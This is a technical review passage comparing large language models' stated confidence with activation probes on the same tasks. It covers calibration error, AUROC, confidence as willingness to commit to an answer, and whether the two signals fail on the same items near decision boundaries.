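In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used both a model's verbal reports and a probe to predict whether the model's answers would prove right. Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events, gave each answer with a probability that it was right. The probe used pooled activations from the model's reasoning.

On 3,020 forecasts, the probe and the verbal report were almost equally good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe's calibration error was 0.044, while the report's was 0.093. The reported probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 and overconfident above it. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 0.93 were correct 70% of the time. The similar AUROCs don't show whether the probe and the report misranked the same forecasts.

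The probe stayed better calibrated on news sources that were absent from the training data, but by a smaller margin.

| Questions based on | Probe's calibration error | Report's calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

On the Al Jazeera questions, the report's AUROC fell to 0.587, so recalibration alone couldn't have made it useful there.

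We would expect the probe to have some advantage in calibration because it was trained on thousands of forecasts labelled right or wrong. Sarfati and colleagues gave verbal reports a similar benefit in a test on competition mathematics by adjusting the stated confidence of a model trained to give calibrated reports. The model's calibration error was then 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the next-best signal.

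### Confidence as willingness to commit

Stated confidence may also track a model's commitment to its answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

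In four models that answered without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for confidence given on a ten-step labelled scale, but only 0.018 for confidence computed from the probabilities of the answer options. The computed confidence also predicted correctness better (AUROC 0.62–0.80) than the labelled scale did (0.53–0.65).

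A difference like this could arise even if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 50%, its stated confidence would perfectly predict whether it answered, however poorly it predicted correctness. To check this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model answered, but it predicted correctness at close to chance level.

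In two Gemma models, activations recorded just after the answer predicted the later choice. The directions for the choice and for correctness were roughly perpendicular, though Ying and colleagues show that such directions can still give similar scores. Kazei points out that a model must somewhere represent its own decision to refuse, but may not represent correctness at all, which is a relation between its output and the world. A verbal report can thus fail because the model's willingness to commit does not match the evidence, and a probe trained on truth labels need not share that failure.

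Reports from larger models may be more useful. All seven small chat models in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) failed a basic validity test of numerical confidence. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), 28 of 33 frontier models passed such a test on exam questions. But for the 20 models that also took a test in which they kept or withdrew their answers, performance on one test did not predict performance on the other. So the instability across formats that Ghosh and colleagues found also occurs in larger models.

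### Sorting items by distance

None of these comparisons sorts items by how close they are to a boundary. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* for questions about images, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. They varied the difference in contrast and used the gap between the two answers' logits to measure how strongly the model favoured one. As the difference in contrast shrank, Qwen 2.5 7B made more mistakes and the logit gap became smaller.

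The noise model, in which a score is the distance d plus random noise, predicts this. It also makes a less obvious prediction about errors, which the table shows by giving the average size of the score for right and wrong answers when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Distance d | Accuracy | Average size when right | Average size when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.71 |
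| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

Noise rarely pushes an item that is far from the threshold across it, and when it does, the score usually lands just on the wrong side. Confidence should therefore rise with distance from the threshold when the answer is right and fall with distance when it is wrong. Kumaran and colleagues found both trends in all three of their simple visual tasks.

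The point at which a model changes its answer can still be in the wrong place. In a task comparing the sizes of two circles, the model chose the lower circle only about 12.5% of the time when they were equally large. It chose the two equally often only when the lower one was 0.08 larger on the researchers' scale. A probe with a well-placed threshold would be least reliable for circles of equal size, while the model's answers would be least reliable near 0.08, so the two would fail on different images even if they used the same noisy estimate.

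The best evidence on probes along a graded series is still Yuchi and colleagues' work on pairs of numbers. The models got at least 30% of comparisons wrong, while the classifier probes got at most 7% wrong. If both figures describe the same pairs, the probes correctly classified at least three-quarters of the pairs that each model got wrong. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* sorted arithmetic errors by size, but only for a model's answers. No published study seems to have plotted both a truth probe's outputs and verbal reports against distance for the same statements.

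It is therefore unknown whether probes and verbal reports lose accuracy at the same rate near a boundary. They can decline at different rates as wording becomes less familiar, as P(True) and the probes did in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*.

Probes and reports fail together when the model lacks the relevant knowledge or hasn't worked out the answer. Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant ended at a given position. The AUROC was 0.54 for the logit gap and 0.58 for the probe on long paths, and 0.59 and 0.70 on short ones. Misplaced thresholds and the model's willingness to commit to an answer affect reports separately, and a badly chosen truth direction affects only the probe. On present evidence, many of their errors fall on different items, though differences in training labels and thresholds make the overlap look smaller than it is.

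Counting the statements near a boundary that both the probe and the verbal report get wrong would show how much of their noise is shared. Suppose both have well-placed thresholds and normally distributed noise of equal size. Right beside the boundary, each is wrong about half the time. If their noise is independent, both are wrong on about 25% of these statements. If half of the noise variance is shared, the figure rises to about 33%, and if all of it is shared, to about 50%. The probe and the report would each have the same accuracy and AUROC in all three cases.
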